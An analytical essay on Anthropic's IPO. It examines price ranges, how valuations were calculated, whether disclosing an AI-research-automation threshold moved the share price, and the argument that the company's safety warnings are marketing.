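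| 9 November | Released two new models | |
| 10 November | "Have met" the threshold | First price range, $70–78 a share |
| 17 November | Third amendment | Range unchanged |
| 18–19 November | Sold the shares | $83, then $97.17 at the close |

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in the same document as its first price range, one day after it released new models. There is no earlier range to compare it with. The range then stayed the same for a week, which is weak evidence that the news didn't excite buyers, because companies don't revise a range every time demand changes. The final price suggests that demand was stronger than the range implied.

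The valuations are also not quite comparable. Observer calculated that Anthropic would be worth $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, while press reports valued it at about $1.5 trillion at $83. The price rose by only 6%, so most of the difference comes from which shares each figure includes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* says the higher figure includes employees' stock options and restricted shares.

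The sharpest move in the table followed financial news. Saini and Wang reported that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it disclosed financial details at an event, although shares were also falling globally at the time. The investors and analysts WGCU quoted on listing day also talked about the business. One praised the company's growth and dominance, and Brad Gerstner, an early investor, recommended the offering as a way to invest in AI applications. Neither mentioned automated research, though a few quotations can't show why thousands of buyers invested.

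Other movements in the share price could easily hide a real effect from a declaration. Suppose investors think Anthropic is worth $5 trillion if it automates AI research and $1 trillion if it doesn't. If they put the chance at 10%, they value the company at $1.4 trillion. If a declaration raises the chance to 15%, they value it at $1.6 trillion, a gain of 14%. That is a large response to one statement, but it is smaller than the 17% rise on the first day of trading, and many new shares rise that day for reasons unrelated to research. An increase in interest rates from 8% to 9% would cut the present value of a profit ten years away by about 9%, offsetting much of the gain.

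Economists usually deal with this by measuring how a share price moves in the hours after a surprise announcement and subtracting the movement of the whole market. The method needs a continuously updated price, and neither company's shares traded publicly when it made its main declarations. Prediction markets offer a partial substitute. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue, and researchers could check the same markets for 2 and 10 November. Alphabet and Meta trade publicly, but their leaders made most of their remarks about automated research alongside news of advertising and spending.

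The public prices of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore can't show how much, if anything, a research target adds to a valuation. Start-ups with hardly any revenue are a clearer case because sales can't explain their valuations. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reported that Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million and Inherent, another company pursuing self-improvement, $50 million. Investors are clearly willing to pay for the ambition, though they are also paying for the companies' researchers.

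### The case that it is all salesmanship

Sceptics have noticed that Anthropic's warnings suit its fundraising. The company raised $65 billion in late May, submitted its draft prospectus on 1 June and published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. A TheStreet article carried by the Miami Herald said that the safety message and "the growth machine" follow the same calendar. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* describes the June essay as an argument for buying more computing power, and possibly "marketing hype". On this view, the risk section of the prospectus is also an advertisement, since a warning that Claude may soon transform AI research suggests that investors are buying something extraordinary. 凤凰网 reports that sceptics also see a prospectus as partly promotional.

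David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the warnings seriously and raised a different objection. He told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. If he is right, buyers should worry about the promise to keep people in control even if the prospectus is entirely accurate.

The timing doesn't count for much by itself, because a company that raises money several times a year and publishes constantly will often do both in the same week. The threshold disclosure is the best evidence against the advertising theory. Anthropic could have publicised it loudly to impress buyers, but put it in the section on risks and added that it was still "evaluating the implications". The determination also triggers plans for closer monitoring and tighter security, which cost money. A sceptic can answer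 that journalists were certain to find the sentence, as they did within days. Still, the company accepted legal liability for a claim that it could have left as "may imminently meet", and the stronger version probably alarmed some buyers while exciting others.

Mowshowitz had the opposite complaint. He thought Anthropic was trying to look like a normal company and had played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reported that Amodei pledged on listing day to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary". Eleven days later he announced the delay to the next model's pretraining and a pause in general releases of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker reported that no safety incident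 had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

A buyer who had trusted Mowshowitz's reading would have been surprised by the delay, which didn't clearly benefit shareholders. The law offers such a buyer little help, because a later change of plan doesn't make a prospectus false if it was true when it took effect. Still, the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than anything in the offering documents, because it put revenue from the next model at risk.

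OpenAI will face the same choice over wording when it publishes its prospectus. If it repeats the target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, buyers will be able to hold it to that statement in a way that nobody could hold Altman to his livestream remarks. It may prefer the softer June version, which used "may" and "significant fraction". It could also leave the date out, but buyers could then ask why the prospectus omits what Altman called the core thrust of the company's research.
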